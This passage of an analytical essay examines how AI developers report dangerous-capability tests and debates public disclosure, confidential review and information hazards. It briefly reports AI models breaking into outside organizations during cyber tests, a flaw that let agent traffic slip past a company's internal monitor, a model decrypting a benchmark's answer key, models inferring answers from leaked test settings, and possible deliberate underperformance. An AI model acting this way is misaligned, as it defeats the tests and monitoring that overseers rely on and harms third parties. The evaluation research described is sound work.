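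Neither score is enough to establish the verdict. A perfect result on ExploitBench shows that the benchmark is too easy to measure the limits of Astra's ability, but not how Astra would perform against hardened critical systems. The 42.4% score could be more alarming than the perfect one if the tasks are harder. The most direct evidence for the first condition would be the working exploits, which OpenAI could hardly publish while the flaws remained unfixed. Without them, the public case for the designation relies heavily on expert judgement.

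Readers may reasonably ask for less proof here than they would of a claim that Astra was safe. The Critical designation committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards and blocked advanced uses such as exploit creation at launch. A company has less reason to invent such a result than a low one, though a reputation for exceptional hacking ability might also attract customers who want to defend their systems. If OpenAI exaggerated, the likely result was excessive caution, whereas an unsupported claim that Astra fell below Critical could have put people at risk.

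OpenAI keeps adding to the Astra card after release and logs the additions. On 22 September, it noted in the main text that it had updated some alignment evaluations, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix (OpenAI, 2026). A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

### Meta's report for each version

Meta puts its dangerous-capability results and its other safety results in one document, called a Safety & Preparedness Report. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, the company introduced these reports with a revised risk policy that covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and, for the first time, loss of control.

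Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* opens with the evaluations for those three areas and the evidence behind the decision to launch, then covers everyday content safety. Meta concludes that deploying Muse Spark within its assistant, Meta AI, presents "acceptable levels of residual risks". Residual risk is what remains after safeguards, so it can be acceptable even if the model would be dangerous without them. Meta's initial assessment found high risk in chemistry and biology before the company applied several layers of safeguards, according to *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*, a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur.

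The acceptable rating therefore depends on the model staying "within Meta AI", an assistant whose inputs and outputs Meta can filter. If Meta released the model's weights, users could run the model without those filters, and the rating would no longer apply. Readers judging a different kind of release would want the high initial rating and the evidence for it.

Meta has written further reports as the model changed. Muse Spark Contemplating adds extended reasoning and several agents working together, either of which might let the same underlying model do more. For the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta repeated only the earlier tests most relevant to the added reasoning ability. This is efficient, but readers need the original report for the tests Meta didn't repeat, and they have to trust Meta to have picked the right ones.

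Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers all three risk areas again and adds accounts of how Meta decided to deploy the model, ran the tests and protects the weights. For some new tests, Meta left out comparisons with the first Muse Spark, so readers can see how version 1.1 scored but may not be able to tell whether the ability is new.

It isn't clear whether people could use the first Muse Spark before Meta published the report on it. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, AllMind's summary of Meta's announcement, says that Meta is publishing its new policy and "will issue" the report, which suggests a delay of unknown length.

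### xAI's model cards

xAI has moved from publishing nothing at launch to including dangerous-capability results in its model cards. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and claimed to have run internal evaluations, wrote Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the release. In it the company disclosed that Grok 4's biology abilities significantly exceeded those of human experts on its baselines, and called this the area of highest concern. The missing report had thus covered a serious finding, and people had been using the model for weeks.

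xAI also states in the card that it did not test for radiological or nuclear risks, on the grounds that strong international controls already exist. Readers may disagree with that choice, but they know that xAI is not withholding results for these risks.

By April 2026, xAI's model cards regularly included these tests. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has sections on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, with the method and results for each. xAI offers Grok 4.20 both as a single agent and as a group of agents, but ran its evaluations on the single agent unless it noted otherwise. If the group can do more, the scores may understate the capabilities available to users. Meta treated the same kind of change, from a single agent to a group, as a reason to write a new report.

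Since then xAI has published its cards under the name SpaceXAI. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists CyberGym and HackerBench among its cyber tests. Its biology tests include the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. WMDP is easy to run, but it provides limited evidence about weapons because someone can know the right answer and still fail in the laboratory. For Grok 4.6, the company added a test of biology work by agents, which may be a better measure of practical ability.

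At least two versions of the Grok 4.5 card are online under the same title. The cyber section starts on page 19 of one and page 14 of the other, and the sections on factual accuracy differ. Both list the same cyber tests, so the differences may not affect the dangerous-capability results, but citations of the card need to specify the version.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* states that its primary purpose is to detail what the model can do and "where this model is most useful". The card also reports safety results, but a document written mainly to help customers choose a model is a poor place for a long argument about whether the risk is acceptable.

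SpaceXAI has promised broader testing before release and more third-party evaluations. In one outside result that is already public, LatchBio, a biology software company, found that Grok 4.6 was the only model in its comparison to score above 50% both at refusing dangerous biology requests and at answering routine ones. Grok 4.6 did well relative to the other models, but a refusal rate just above 50% would still let nearly half of the dangerous requests through, so the ranking alone doesn't show that its safeguards are strong.

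### The arrangements side by side

Companies replace their flagship models so quickly that the documents are soon out of date. Models newer than those below include Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November in Anthropic's *Announcements*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Developer | Flagship | Place of the results | Timing | Outside testers the company names | Stated redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
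| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Separate report, with a short model card | Report dated only October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | System card; wider argument in Risk Reports | Card with each release; Risk Report every three to six months | METR | Marked in Risk Reports, on four main grounds |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | System card | First warning 27 days before release; card at release | Unknown | Unknown |
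| Meta | Muse Spark | Safety & Preparedness Report | Unknown; possibly after release | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | Model card | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An "unknown" in the redactions column could mean that a company published everything it wrote or that it cut text without marking the cuts. Anthropic looks the most secretive in that column only because it has told readers about its cuts.

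### When the tester publishes

In all these documents, the developer decides how to present an outside tester's work, but some testers publish their own findings. Irregular, a security company, tested Muse Spark on simulated multi-stage attacks and on separate tasks such as writing exploits and avoiding detection. Its paper *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* credits the model with solid basic cyber knowledge. Readers can compare that account with Meta's, though Irregular did the work as part of a new collaboration with Meta, which it may want to continue.

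A government tester has less commercial reason to please a developer. Anthropic published the results of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests of Claude Opus 5 in its system card, but the institute also published its own report on Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, the institute chose which results to include and how to describe them, and it can answer questions about its methods without going through Anthropic. If Anthropic had left an awkward finding out of its own card, the public might still have learned of it from the institute.

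This independence has limits. A government body usually needs the developer's cooperation to examine a model before release, unless a law gives it a right to test, and it may avoid publishing something that would make it lose that access. It can also keep findings private for national security reasons. A published government report is useful evidence about the tests it covers, but it may not include everything the government found.

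The American government's handling of Anthropic's models shows how little the public may see. In June 2026 it restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of concerns about their capabilities, according to Hindustan Times. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and later let a smaller group of users have Mythos 5 again. The public could infer from the restrictions that officials took the models' capabilities seriously, but could not infer any test scores. If private government tests informed the decision, Anthropic's promise to mark redactions would not necessarily reveal them, because there would be nothing to mark if the company had never put the results in a Risk Report.

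Government officials aren't guaranteed access either. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations during cyber evaluations, members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar asked for details, and the company replied on 24 August. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office listed questions it considered not fully answered. The lawmakers still wanted to know which models, dates and types of evaluation Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three known incidents were the only ones. They also asked what instructions the models had received and what the models' reasoning showed.

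## Three views of what should be public

Casar's office was asking for facts that only Anthropic held. Every withheld result raises the question of who should see it, and people who have written about this mostly give one of three answers. Some want developers to publish the results with the model. Others want developers to leave the detailed results out of the model report and either share them with a smaller audience or release them later. A third group wants developers to show the details to independent reviewers, who would then publish their findings.

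A person can hold more than one of these views. Chris Painter of METR and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-authored both a standard for public reporting and a proposal for confidential audits, although the proposal states that its co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

### Publish the results with the model

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, make a detailed case for publication. They propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which they revised after comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. Together with the complaints of people who have criticized thin model reports, their argument comes to this:

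1. People outside the company bear the risk, so they need evidence to decide how cautious to be.
2. Outsiders can check a developer's promises and safety claims only against evidence.
3. Testing for dangerous capabilities is a young science, and testers improve their methods by reading and criticizing each other's.
4. A late report can't inform the decision it concerns.
5. Developers should therefore publish their results and methods when they release the model.

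Brundage and colleagues prefer a different remedy, but they state the first premise most plainly. They call outsiders "the ones most affected" by what these companies build, with little ability to scrutinize it. McCaslin and colleagues want governments to have the evidence to avoid "both excessive and insufficient caution", which a verdict alone doesn't provide. They also value results for forecasting. If scores on a biology test climb from one model to the next, governments and people working on defences can start preparing before any model crosses a threshold. For that purpose, results from a model that the developer judged safe are worth publishing too.

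McCaslin and colleagues support the second premise with examples from other industries. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, tobacco companies promoted flawed research, and Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. These cases don't all support the same remedy. Requiring Merck to publish its trial data in full might well have exposed what it was hiding. But Volkswagen's figures were false, so a longer report containing them would not have helped. Detecting that kind of deception requires someone outside the company who can rerun the test.

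McCaslin and colleagues' main criticism of AI model reports is that they "frequently omit basic methodological details". For example, a company may claim that its model beats the average human without saying which humans it means, or may report results only with the model's safeguards switched on.

One of their examples shows how a small omission can mislead, and it also bears on the third premise. OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a published set of questions about laboratory protocols, but first changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues agree that such changes can improve a test. But scores on the old and new versions mean different things, and other researchers can learn from the change only if the company documents it well.

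McCaslin and colleagues point out that medicine, the social sciences and machine learning all adopted reporting standards when they had similar trouble. Companies could reply that they already share details with national AI safety institutes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) answers that the methods are still immature and that pre-release testing sometimes happens under severe time pressure. A few official testers in a hurry can miss a mistake that a larger group of readers might catch.

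The fourth premise comes more from critics such as the British lawmakers, who asked Google to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable. Taken strictly, it supports a stronger demand than theirs, because a report published on release day is too late to influence the release. Such a report can still help a hospital decide whether to use the model or a government decide how to respond, but outsiders need results earlier to have a say in the release itself, as when OpenAI gave warning about GPT-6 Astra nearly four weeks ahead. Timing matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, and McCaslin and colleagues single out these releases because the developer can't recall the copies.

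They also want the evidence for each test in one document, so that nothing important will "slip through the cracks". Under their standard, a company that leaves a human comparison score out of its report gets no credit if the score appears in someone else's paper. Google's current practice of publishing a separate safety report, as it did for Gemini 4 Argon, could satisfy this rule as long as the report contains everything a reader needs to interpret each test.

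### Hold the detailed results apart

The case for holding results back can draw on five reasons, which don't all come from the companies themselves:

1. Details of a dangerous-capability test can help attackers or give them ideas.
2. Publishing the test material can spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers in training.
3. The details can reveal trade secrets.
4. If every bad result becomes public, companies may not look as hard for bad results.
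5. A full report takes time to write, and the release would have to wait for it.

Anyone who accepts these arguments will conclude that a developer should publish a short account of its evaluations with the model, and either share the rest with a smaller audience or publish it later.

The fullest industry statement is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief that reflects the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member AI companies. It gives only the first and third of the five reasons. Anthropic's redaction policy and the Seoul commitments also allow for both reasons. Google has said where it puts its full results but much less about why it separates them.

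The Frontier Model Forum worries about two kinds of harm to the public. An information hazard is true information that is useful to an attacker. An attention hazard arises when a report makes more people aware that AI could help with a biological weapon, even if it doesn't explain how. On its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Forum applies this concern to its own output and promises to publish there only after careful review by experts.

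The brief sorts information about biology tests into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, general method, headline findings, full results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, how testers enhanced the model |
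| Private | The developer and, where they need it for a decision, evaluators or government bodies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

The Forum would move information to a wider audience only with "high confidence that greater circulation will not lead to" either hazard. This precautionary rule puts a heavy burden of proof on whoever wants to publish, since nobody can be very confident about what a stranger will do with a document.

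Even so, the public tier is fairly broad, covering the model's benchmark accuracy, human participants' results, and the general level of risk before and after safeguards. A model card with no biology results, such as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a month later, would fall short of this guidance. The Forum calls its recommendations general rather than absolute, so a company could claim an exception, but it would need a reason specific to that model.

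The brief is more troubling in that how much the public learns can depend on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond the overall risk level. It also reports that some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Both ideas make sense for safety, because knowing how a model failed is less useful to an attacker than knowing how it succeeded. But together they would give the public the most evidence about the least dangerous models. Someone who starts from the premise that outsiders bear the risk would want the most evidence about the most dangerous ones.

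The brief mentions trade secrets mainly when discussing training data and tests that companies have built for themselves. The Forum places the details of elicitation in the middle tier because they could help people misuse a model, but it concedes that many experts would publish them and that it found no consensus. As a compromise, it suggests reporting how many hours testers spent, or general facts such as whether the model had tools. Withholding the details is a serious loss, because a reader who sees a low score needs them to judge whether the model lacks the capability or the testers did too little to elicit it.

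The argument about spoiled tests is serious, even though the Frontier Model Forum doesn't make it in its brief. In its paper on capability assessments, the Forum tells testers to verify that no test data has got into a model's training data, but as good testing practice rather than as a reason for secrecy. In the brief, it keeps private test sets out of public view because they may contain hazardous knowledge or be proprietary.

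In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) best state the worry that exposure will discourage candid testing, though they don't think it justifies secrecy. They discuss giving outside evaluators access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and expect companies to fear both legal and reputational harm from what such evaluators find. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court made the bank hand over a report by its own security consultant. Charnock and colleagues warn of a "chilling effect" if companies that volunteer for scrutiny take on legal risks that others avoid. A company's own test team could feel similar pressure, since managers who expect a bad score to make headlines have a reason not to pay for a more searching test. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies will "to a large extent" have to accept these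 risks, because an assessment that couldn't find anything embarrassing would give little assurance.

As for delay, McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write model reports on "aggressive commercial schedules" and that testers work under intense time pressure. They conclude that companies need a common template, and that many of the items they ask for take only a few sentences. Even if that is too optimistic, concern about delay can justify only a late report. Some of the danger to the public also justifies only later publication. The Forum itself suggests that developers could share a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Trade secrets may last much longer, but a company can still show the material to someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

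### Let independent reviewers see the details

Brundage and colleagues think that publication can't do the whole job however well companies do it. "Transparency alone cannot enable well-calibrated trust", they write, in the most advanced AI systems and the companies that build them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of what outsiders would need to know is rightly confidential.
2. Much of it takes expert judgement to interpret.
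3. A company that assesses its own product has a conflict of interest.
4. Other industries already let independent experts examine confidential records and publish conclusions that the public relies on.
5. AI companies should therefore open their records to independent auditors, who would report publicly on what they find.

Brundage and colleagues expect the first premise to matter more over time. Developers may use their most dangerous models only internally or offer them only to certain customers, as Anthropic has done with Model 2 and its Mythos models. As criminals and governments misuse AI more, companies may publish less about weak points. Systems made of many interacting models will be harder to understand from their outputs, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test.

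They also object to reporting on one model at a time. A developer runs many systems at once, including unfinished versions, models adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A report can be accurate about its model and still give a false impression of the company's overall risk if the company is also running a more dangerous system.

The best evidence for this view is a flaw that the company didn't know about. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting caused the monitoring system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made it much less likely that anyone would check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.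 Even an honest report from Anthropic could not have disclosed it, because a developer can only publish what it has already found. The flaw was in monitoring, not in a dangerous-capability test, but a company can also miss a mistake in how it tested a model.

Brundage and colleagues support the third and fourth premises with examples from other industries, though some of these also show how outside auditing can fail. They blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on letting the company certify too much of its own work. Financial audits show that outsiders can examine very sensitive records under professional rules, but auditors failed badly at Enron and Wirecard. The paper treats those failures as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so their auditors could easily end up in the same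 position.

Brundage and colleagues would allow the public version of an auditor's report to be summarized or redacted, while the full report goes to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with the evidence behind the findings and an account of what the evaluators couldn't establish. They also consider three lower levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, and a summary. They warn that a bare statement could create a false sense of security, because people might take a review as a sign that the company passed. A summary gives the findings but not enough evidence to judge them.

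The third view, then, does not necessarily call for publishing only conclusions. Unlike the other papers, Charnock and colleagues focus mainly on how developers use AI inside their own companies. They consider tests of a finished model before release important but outside their scope. Their arguments about disclosure apply to reviews in general, but an evaluator who followed their plan might not check a biology score in a system card.

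Leading developers have started to endorse this kind of review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment. A year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, had been more guarded. In its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), member firms describe outside assessments as something to use "where appropriate". The Forum accepts that these assessments can build confidence in safety claims but adds that they "are not the only measure for doing so", and it notes that few organizations can carry them out rigorously and securely.

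### Where the views overlap

Hardly anyone in this debate wants companies to publish every test question. McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one sample question and answer per test, and they let the company black out major parts. In their invented example about modifying a virus, they remove the pathogen's name, the genetic targets and about a thousand words of procedure. The reader still learns what kind of task it was and that it was slightly harder than the test's average question. The Forum's brief similarly recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark with the hazardous details removed.

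All three groups also want the public to get some results. Brundage and colleagues, who argue hardest for confidential access, write that AI companies "could and should share more information publicly than they do today". They see audits as an addition to public reporting and would not accept them as an excuse for a less detailed model card.

McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave details that are too dangerous to publish out of its model report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. Someone can therefore consistently support both public reporting and confidential review, as Painter and Bommasani apparently do.

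The Frontier Model Forum's trusted networks look similar but serve a different purpose. *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that member firms signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* says the group also wants to share tools and resources too sensitive to release. This sharing may help companies defend their models against a new attack. But the recipients have no stated duty to tell anyone whether a developer's public account is correct, and other developers have their own commercial interests. A government agency or researcher in the network could say whether the account is correct, if the developer agreed to let them comment publicly.

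The two sides may be closer on threat models than they appear. The Forum would keep a "fully specified" threat model within trusted networks, while McCaslin and colleagues want the public to know what kind of attacker and attack each test concerns. Their sample text describes a small group of novices with about $15,000 trying to make a dangerous pathogen, with laboratory technique as a major barrier. That might be general enough for the Forum to accept. The two sides clearly disagree about how much interpretation of the results to publish. McCaslin and colleagues want a company to publish which scores would count as evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and to disclose whether it chose those scores before or after the test. The Forum would keep detailed interpretation mostly private and release some of it at a high level.

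### Four points of disagreement

The Forum assumes that publication might add risk and asks for strong confidence before anything reaches a wider audience. McCaslin and colleagues agree that publishing certain details is dangerous, but they expect a developer to publish the rest and have an independent party vouch for what it leaves out. The risk may differ between scores, methods and test questions, so a single rule for all three would probably be wrong. If attackers gain little from scores and general methods, the case for withholding those rests mainly on trade secrets and convenience, but if they gain a lot, supporters of publication would have to settle for headline findings and statements from reviewers.

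People also disagree about how much outsiders can learn from even a full report. McCaslin and colleagues claim only that good reporting lets readers judge the tests. A company could meet their standard with "highly flawed" evaluations if its report gave an expert enough information to see the flaws. Brundage and colleagues doubt that public information is usually enough to judge the tests, for instance to tell whether a result holds outside the test conditions. If they are right about the best reports as well as typical ones, the public loses less when a company withholds a report than critics of withholding suppose, but it also has less reason to trust a company that publishes one.

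Another dispute is whether anyone can verify an unpublished result. Publication doesn't guarantee verification either. McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to reproduce some results even from a very detailed report, because the developer used a private model version, tools or test. Reviewers with access could rerun a sample of the company's tests, as Brundage and colleagues propose for more thorough audits. That would show whether those results were correct. Showing that the company had handed over all its results would be harder, because reviewers can't rerun tests they don't know about.

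The case for confidential review also depends on whether reviewers are free to speak. Charnock and colleagues consider letting a developer withdraw before the findings come out, which might persuade more companies to take part. If a developer withdrew, the public would learn the purpose and dates of the review but not that it went badly. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, their terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Amodei has proposed a narrower rule for embedded evaluators that would let a company remove sensitive material but not cut a finding just because it was unfavourable.

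## Whether publishing results helps attackers or spoils the tests

Whether a finding is sensitive depends on how much of it a developer would publish. An evaluation can yield a verdict, a score, test questions, techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and pages of model output, which would help an attacker to very different degrees. The second and third columns of the table below are judgements, because there is little direct evidence of what attackers gain from model reports.

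| Layer | What an attacker could gain | What an honest reader loses without it | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the test took place | Almost nothing | Any way to notice a gap | Public |
| Threshold verdict | A hint about which models are worth misusing or stealing | The reason for the choice of safeguards | Public |
| Overall score | A rough ranking of models | A check on the verdict, and a trend over time | Often public |
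| Score by subtask | A rough map of where a model helps most | Whether the model fails at a step attackers can't do without | Sometimes public |
| Elicitation method | Techniques for getting more out of a model | Whether a low score means weak ability or weak testing | Public in outline |
| Test items | Hazardous answers, or the names of flawed software | A check on whether the test measures the right thing | Private for many in-house tests |
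| Model's outputs | Possibly a working method or exploit | A check on the grading | Selected extracts |

### One biology test, layer by layer

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 60 multiple-choice questions that the company wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They cover five stages in making a biological threat and focus on practical knowledge that people normally gain only by working in the field. OpenAI keeps the questions private but publishes the score and the 80% baseline it is compared with, which comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

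Astra answered 38 questions correctly and scored 63.33%, well below the bar. OpenAI also calculates a second score that counts every refusal as a success, because someone who got round the refusals might get the answer. Counting the 16 questions Astra declined raises its score to 90%, so whether it clears the bar depends on how refusals are treated. Publishing both numbers gives an attacker almost no information, while a reader who saw only the first would think the model had clearly fallen short.

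SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, corrects for refusals by leaving out the questions a model refused to answer. On this test, that would give a score of about 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both corrections are reasonable, but anyone comparing scores needs to know which one the tester used.

OpenAI doesn't break this score down by stage. A breakdown might show attackers where the model helps most, but anyone with access to the model could find that out by asking it questions. The omission hurts honest readers more than attackers, because a model that is strong at four stages and hopeless at the fifth is less dangerous than its average suggests. The stage scores would be rough, though. If each stage has about a dozen questions, a model with a true success rate of 80% at one stage could easily score 67% or 92% there.

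Whether to publish elicitation methods is harder to judge. OpenAI discloses that it tried several, including different prompts and software tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some work on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but adds that methods for eliciting more of these capabilities "could be sensitive to share". A description such as "the model had web search and a Python environment" would give an attacker little help. The case for withholding a prompt that reliably gets hazardous answers is much stronger, because an attacker could use it almost directly.

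The case for withholding material is strongest for the questions and the model's answers. With its answer key, this test would also serve as a troubleshooting guide, and the model's correct answers would be nearly as useful. But withholding them prevents outside biologists from checking whether the questions really require hands-on experience.

SecureBio's report on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 shows that a tester can publish useful detail while withholding sensitive content. For nine protein-design tasks, it gives the purpose, tools and scoring rule. It also quotes the model, replacing sensitive words with bracketed descriptions. Readers can still see from the quotation that the model sometimes said it was refusing but then gave part of the answer, presented as a safer alternative. A high refusal rate can therefore overstate how safe a model is.

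### One cyber test, layer by layer

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench contains 22 challenges in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. Astra succeeded on 10, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one. OpenAI also reports Astra's results by type of target. It succeeded on four of five runtimes (which execute code), five of 14 parsers (which read files) and one of three proxies (which control outgoing traffic).

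The company withholds the names of the software because all but one of the flaws were zero-days, meaning the maintainers didn't yet know about them. An attacker who learned just the name of a program that an AI model had broken into would know where to look, and could point a similar model at it. The breakdown by type gives away much less, because each category contains many programs.

OpenAI's most important cyber evidence comes from longer tests on real products, and the company published more about their set-up than one might expect. Astra had web access and could use up to 64 subagents, and the supervising experts weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours it had broken into a version of a browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI withheld the product names, detailed configurations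 and mechanics of the exploits.

That leaves readers unable to check how well protected the targets were, which the Critical verdict depends on. Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra and found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI reports a complete exploit against a hardened operating-system kernel. Both can be true, since the targets may have differed, but readers can't tell without the configurations. OpenAI could publish them once the maintainers have fixed the flaws.

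### The information-hazard argument

The best-known version of the general argument for withholding information is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper on information hazards. The paper distinguishes several kinds, including data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and idea hazards, where a general idea creates a risk even without the details. Test items and model outputs can be data hazards. A new elicitation technique may be an idea hazard, while a headline about a dangerous score could at most draw attention to a possibility.

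If even one malicious reader could cause mass casualties, a small increase in that reader's chance of success may outweigh a modest benefit to thousands of honest readers. A developer can also release withheld results later, but can't undo publication. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), which cites Bostrom, recommends that research organizations share what they learn as widely as they can and give sensitive details only to vetted experts and authorities.

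Biologists faced this choice in 2011, when two teams produced bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods, which is close to the rule that many people now propose for AI evaluations. The following year the board reversed itself and supported publishing revised versions of the papers, partly because the information might help people watching for dangerous strains in nature. The reversal suggests that withholding details can also hinder defenders.

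One objection to withholding scores is that an attacker can try the model. This objection is strong for released models, and almost decisive for public benchmarks, because the attacker could run the same test. It is weaker for helpful-only models and models that a company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because outsiders can't try them. A thief might use a high score to choose which weights to steal, but would probably guess anyway that a leading company's newest internal model is worth having.

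Published results could also save an attacker some time choosing between models. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of its questions about human pathogens, while the GPT-5.5 version it tested, with content filters off, refused 0.1%. But an attacker would learn much the same thing about the products on sale by asking them questions for a few minutes.

The other main objection is that concealment slows defenders. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that gave bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code, a weakness researchers discovered only after the system's release. Outsiders find such weaknesses partly because they know what to look for.

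Often only a small group needs a particular detail. OpenAI's card includes a SecureBio test of whether a model can help someone evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. One of Astra's responses was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both scoring criteria, although SecureBio's experts doubted it was practical. The public needs that finding to understand the risk, but only the companies that screen orders need the response itself, which SecureBio could give them privately.

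Test names and scores, on the other hand, are very useful to critics of a company's verdict, even without the hazardous material. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's biological-risk verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 and noted that, to its knowledge, the newest automated test for the CB-2 threshold dated from a May system card. Names and scores also let readers make some comparisons between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both report a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell package themselves. Astra scored 0.528 on it, against OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.600.

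### How far the comparison with software flaws holds

Security researchers have long dealt with a similar problem through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, the maintainer fixes it, and the finder then publishes the details. Many finders set a deadline so that the maintainer can't delay the fix indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, which looks for previously unknown flaws, normally allows 90 days.

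This fits part of a cyber evaluation almost perfectly. OpenAI told the maintainers about the browser and operating-system flaws that Astra found, and the details should become much less dangerous as users install the fixes. It also fits a flaw in a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round refusals). *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI safety hazards their own identifiers, alongside the CVE numbers used for software flaws, so that developers can tell users clearly what they have fixed.

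Unlike a software flaw, a dangerous capability may have no patch. If a model can coach a novice through a difficult laboratory step, the developer can add safeguards to that model, but a published account of the step would stay useful to attackers for years.

Model reports also lack the deadline that an outside finder can set for a software maintainer, because the developer usually both finds the problem and decides when to disclose it. Coordinated disclosure therefore supports delaying publication of exploits and jailbreaks, provided that someone sets an end date. It offers little support for delaying an overall score, since software companies routinely publish how severe a flaw is without publishing working attack code.

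### When a model has seen the answers

Publication can damage a test even if no attacker reads the published material. Test items or their answers can get into a model's training data, which is called contamination, and a high score may then reflect memorization rather than capability.

OpenAI suspects that prior knowledge of public flaws may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine that Chrome uses. Astra got that score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different known flaw and used that to run its own code.

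To check, OpenAI built a new version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still ran its own code on the targets far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days. Memory can't easily explain that improvement. Reporting a public test alongside a fresh private one, as OpenAI did, is better than relying on either alone, because outsiders can rerun the public test and contamination is less likely to affect the private one.

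A model can also find answers during the test. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted the protected answers, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). Encrypting a public answer key is evidently not enough if the model can get the decryption key and code.

The effect on the score was small. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* that improved checks found 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of the test. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. A reader who heard only that the model had cracked the answer key might have dismissed the whole result.

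Private test items can also leak information about their answers. OpenAI published none of the questions in a protein-binding test built on proprietary data, but it is retiring the test partly because the name of a setting that the model could read in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true". Some intermediate versions of the model inferred from this that only one of the five candidates was correct.

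None of these failures came from publishing a score. Training a model on the sentence "Astra scored 63.33%" teaches it nothing about which answers were right. A developer might tune a later model to do well on a familiar test, but it can do that with unpublished scores. The risk of contamination is a good reason to keep test items private and replace them regularly, but not to withhold the results.

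### When a model knows it is being tested

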